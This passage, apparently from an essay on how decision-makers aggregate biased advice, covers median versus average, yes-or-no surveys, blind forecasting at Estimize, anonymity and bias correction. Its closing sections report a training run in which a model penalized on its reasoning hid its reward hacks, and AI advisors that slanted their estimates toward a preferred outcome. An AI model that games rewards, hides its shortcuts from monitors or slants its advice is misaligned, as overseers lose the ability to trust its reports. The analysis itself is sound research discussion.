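The median doesn't even make these members honest. Suppose an unbiased member finds a score of 10 and her colleagues report honestly. Her report decides the matter only if it falls between theirs. If she says 7.5 and that is the middle report, her colleagues' scores will average 3.75 and 8.75, so the right answer is 7.5. She therefore does better to report 7.5 than 10. By our calculation, the board would make smaller errors by averaging exaggerated reports than by taking the median of unbiased members' reports:

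| How the board decides | Typical (root-mean-square) error |
|---|---|
| Ignores its members and assumes a score of 5 | 1.67 |
| Median of honest reports | 1.05 |
| Median, when unbiased members shade their reports in equilibrium | 0.75 |
| Average, when two members have opposing biases and exaggerate | 0.55 |

The median does much better when advisors all estimate the same quantity. It protects against one wild report with only a modest loss of accuracy. If the advisors' errors are independent and normally distributed, the median of a large group is about as accurate as the average of a group 64% as large.

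### Questions that leave no room to exaggerate

Kawamura recommends yes-or-no questions for large consultations, and the answers lose less information than one might expect. In his example of residents and public spending, we can measure how much of the authority's expected squared error each kind of survey removes with ten residents:

| Survey | Share of the error removed |
|---|---|
| Honest numbers (not an equilibrium) | 100% |
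| Five answers, corrected for exaggeration | 77% |
| Yes or no | 75% |
| Five answers, taken at face value | 53% |

An authority that understands residents' incentives gains almost nothing by letting them give answers other than yes or no, and one that doesn't would do much better with a yes-or-no question.

*Kohei Kawamura on designing and interpreting customer reviews*, a short guide for a general audience, suggests that people faced with many online reviews might ignore the star ratings and count how many reviewers liked the product. Its example is YouTube, which replaced its five-star ratings with "like" and "dislike". The guide attributes the large numbers of one-star and five-star reviews on other sites to exaggeration, though another reason may be that people with mild opinions don't bother to write reviews.

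Asking a yes-or-no question doesn't protect a decision-maker from an advisor who wants a different decision. Feddersen and Gradwohl's *Decentralized Advice* describes experts who advise a city on whether to build a solar plant. The experts want it built if it is more likely than not to be cost-effective, while the city manager wants to be at least 75% sure. Suppose the plant is initially as likely to be cost-effective as not, and each of five experts has a private signal that is right 60% of the time. If the experts vote honestly and the manager sees the votes, she will build only if at least four vote yes.

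An expert with a bad signal can then reason that her vote matters only if the other four split three to one in favor. In that case, the plant has a 60% chance of being cost-effective even after counting her bad signal, so she wants it built and votes yes. All five experts reason this way, so they stop voting honestly and the manager learns nothing from their votes.

The committee could instead hide its votes and announce only what the majority thinks. With five experts, the majority would be right 68% of the time, which isn't enough for this manager. With eleven, it would be right just over 75% of the time, and she would follow it.

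Publishing the votes leads experts to vote honestly if there is a second manager who needs to be only 25% sure. This eager manager builds unless at least four of the five experts vote no. An expert with a bad signal can now change a decision in two cases. If her colleagues split three to one in favor, a false yes gets the cautious manager to build, as the expert wants. If they split three to one against, a false yes gets the eager manager to build a plant that is probably a waste of money. Her bad signal makes the second split somewhat more likely (27% versus 23%), and a mistake there is worse for her, so she votes honestly. Both managers then learn everything the experts know. Feddersen and Gradwohl find that this result fails if the experts speak in turn instead of voting simultaneously.

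### Limits on what advisors can report

Widening the board's scale didn't change its decisions, but narrowing it might seem an improvement, since members would have less room to exaggerate. Rausser and colleagues show that a scale narrower than the range of true scores makes decisions worse. We calculate the following for the same three-member board:

| Permitted reports | Points the enthusiast adds when the limit allows | Typical error of the decision |
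|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | 0.9 | 1.21 |
| 2 to 8 | 1.9 | 0.60 |
| 0 to 10 | 3.9 | 0.55 |
| −10 to 20 | 13.9 | 0.55 |

The narrowest scale cuts the enthusiast's exaggeration by three quarters but more than doubles the board's error. The reform would therefore seem successful if judged only by how honest the reports looked.

Kawamura's advice to restrict answers doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because his authority works out what each answer means before it acts, while the board averages whatever numbers it gets. Rausser and colleagues suggest that mechanical averaging survives partly because institutions that publish averages have to provide a passive service, without reinterpreting what contributors submit.

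### Hiding what others think

An advisor can't copy colleagues whose views she hasn't seen. The best test of this comes from Estimize, a website where professionals, students and others forecast company earnings. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) reports an experiment that the researchers persuaded the site to run in 2015. For randomly chosen stocks, the site hid other users' forecasts and their average from randomly chosen visitors. The researchers then paired each "blind" forecast with the nearest one in time by someone who could see that information.

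Each of 103 earnings announcements had at least 15 pairs of forecasts. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate for 62 of those announcements. By our calculation, a result at least that good would occur about 2% of the time if hiding forecasts made no difference. Individual blind forecasts, however, were slightly less accurate, by about 0.2 cents a share.

An example with two forecasters shows how both can be true. Suppose each has an independent signal with an error variance of 1 and no other information. If they report separately, the average of their forecasts has an error variance of 0.5. If the second sees the first forecast and reports the midpoint between it and her own signal, her error variance falls from 1 to 0.5. But the error variance of the average rises to 0.625, because the first signal now has a weight of three quarters. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and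 Huang, 2015), an earlier version of the study, points out that someone who knew how much weight the second forecaster gave the first forecast could recover both signals and lose no accuracy. Usually, however, nobody combining the forecasts knows that weight.

In this example, the midpoint is the second forecaster's honest belief, so she isn't distorting anything. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of independent forecasts, but it gives little evidence of how much forecasters conformed strategically.

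In a pilot with 13 companies, users submitted a forecast without seeing anyone else's, and could then immediately look at the others and revise their own. The average of the original forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. Many of the differences were tiny, such as a hundredth of a cent for Apple, where 133 users took part.

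Estimize adopted blind forecasting for everyone in November 2015. For the same stocks, its average forecast beat the Wall Street consensus 56.7% of the time before the experiment and 64.1% of the time in the year after the switch. Other changes may have contributed to the improvement, and for announcements with more than 30 forecasts it was small enough to be due to chance.

Users who couldn't see one another's forecasts could still see the Wall Street consensus. In the reputation model, the advisor shades her report toward what everyone already knows, so hiding her colleagues' forecasts wouldn't stop her. Hiding others' answers would be more useful where AI agents copy one another's visible choices, although instances of the same model will tend to make the same mistakes even in isolation.

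Hu and Zhao similarly used a published list of opinionated words to find and remove strongly worded sentences from analysts' reports before language models rated the stocks. Accuracy had been close to chance and rose by two to four percentage points, especially for small open-weight models. The filter can't restore facts that an analyst left out because they didn't support the analyst's rating.

### Does anonymity help?

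An anonymous forecast can't help or hurt the advisor's reputation. The Survey of Professional Forecasters identifies its participants only by code numbers. Marinovic and colleagues quote the economist Dean Croushore, who argued in 1993 that anonymity lets forecasters report what they believe, including extreme views, without feeling pressure to conform. He also gave the opposing argument, that forecasters who can't be held accountable may take less care.

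Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts in the anonymous survey were even more dispersed than the signed ones, though they give no figures. If signed forecasts are exaggerated to win attention, as the researchers concluded from the *Business Week* data, the anonymous forecasts should have been closer together.

This doesn't show that anonymity backfires. The two surveys had different participants, and carelessness would also make forecasts more dispersed. Anonymity is also unlikely to affect forecasts that participants had already prepared for publication. Marinovic and colleagues suggest matching individual forecasters across the two surveys, which would at least show how often they gave the same numbers in both.

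Anonymity is riskier when advisors want to change the decision, because fear of embarrassment is one of the few things that restrain them. In our earlier example, the official with a decision weight of 0.1 added 1 point to her forecast. If anonymity cut her concern for accuracy to a tenth of its former level, she would add 1.8 points.

### Correcting for a known bias

If an advisor always adds 0.12, as language models typically did when given that bias, the decision-maker can subtract 0.12 and lose nothing.

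Outside an experiment, the decision-maker has to estimate the bias from the advisor's record, which takes time. In the running example, an honest forecast misses by about 0.7 points in a typical year. She would need about 32 independent outcomes, or eight years of quarterly forecasts, to estimate a constant bias to within a quarter of a point with 95% confidence. The advisor's interests may change during that time. A developer can test a model on thousands of past questions in an afternoon, provided the model has not been exposed to the answers and behaves in the test as it does in use.

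Subtracting an advisor's bias fails when the decision-maker doesn't know which way the advisor leans. Suppose an official is equally likely to be a hawk who adds 0.5 to her forecast or a dove who subtracts 0.5 from it. The average correction is zero, so the committee can only give her forecast less weight. We calculate that it loses about a third of the information in her honest forecast, even though she distorts by the same amount either way.

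Correcting for exaggeration also fails if the advisor adapts. Kawamura warns in his guide that when readers discount extreme reviews, reviewers have even more reason to exaggerate. If a biased advisor keeps adapting, no correction lasts unless the advisor loses something by lying. A deployed model whose training has ended can't respond to the correction, which makes it easier to correct than a person. But if developers train the next version on the decisions that result, that version may learn to exaggerate more, making the old correction too small.

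Even the average of honest forecasts needs correcting, because it gives too much weight to the public estimate. If five forecasters each have a signal as precise as the public information, and their average forecast is 1 point above the public estimate, the best estimate is 1.67 points above it. A decision-maker who makes this adjustment herself removes a well-meaning advisor's reason for exaggerating. But she needs to know that the signals are independent, because the average forecast from five copies of a model with identical information needs no adjustment.

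### Penalizing the distortion one can see

A decision-maker can't observe what an advisor believes, so she can't punish distortion directly. She can only penalize visible signs of it, such as an extreme number or an admission of bias.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. These shortcuts, which researchers call reward hacks, earn a high score without doing the task as intended. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

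According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, the number that went unmentioned in the reasoning roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

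This was one small run, separate from any model Google released, and it concerned shortcuts on tasks rather than forecasts or recommendations. It can't show whether an advisor would learn to hide a bias, or how quickly. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the task. Training that penalizes a visible sign of a behavior rewards any change that removes the sign, and hiding the behavior can be easier than giving it up.

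Such a penalty could remove signs of slanting that some AI advisors already give, such as the statements by Qwen and Gemini models that they were aiming for the good donation. A developer who penalized those statements might get the same slanted estimates with explanations that no longer mention the aim. An advisor penalized for extreme numbers could report moderate ones and slant its choice of evidence instead, which is harder to detect.

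Penalizing a visible sign of exaggeration, such as distance from the consensus, can also distort honest advice. Suppose the official's penalty is the square of her forecast error plus half the square of her distance from the consensus. If she believes the true value is 1 and the consensus is 0, her best report is 0.67, which is closer to the consensus than her honest forecast.

Forecasts have an advantage over written reasoning because they can eventually be checked against the outcome, and the advisor's wording can't affect that check. A developer can penalize only forecast errors, so that the written reasoning remains useful for spotting bias. Google says it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning, and gives the accidental run as an example of why.
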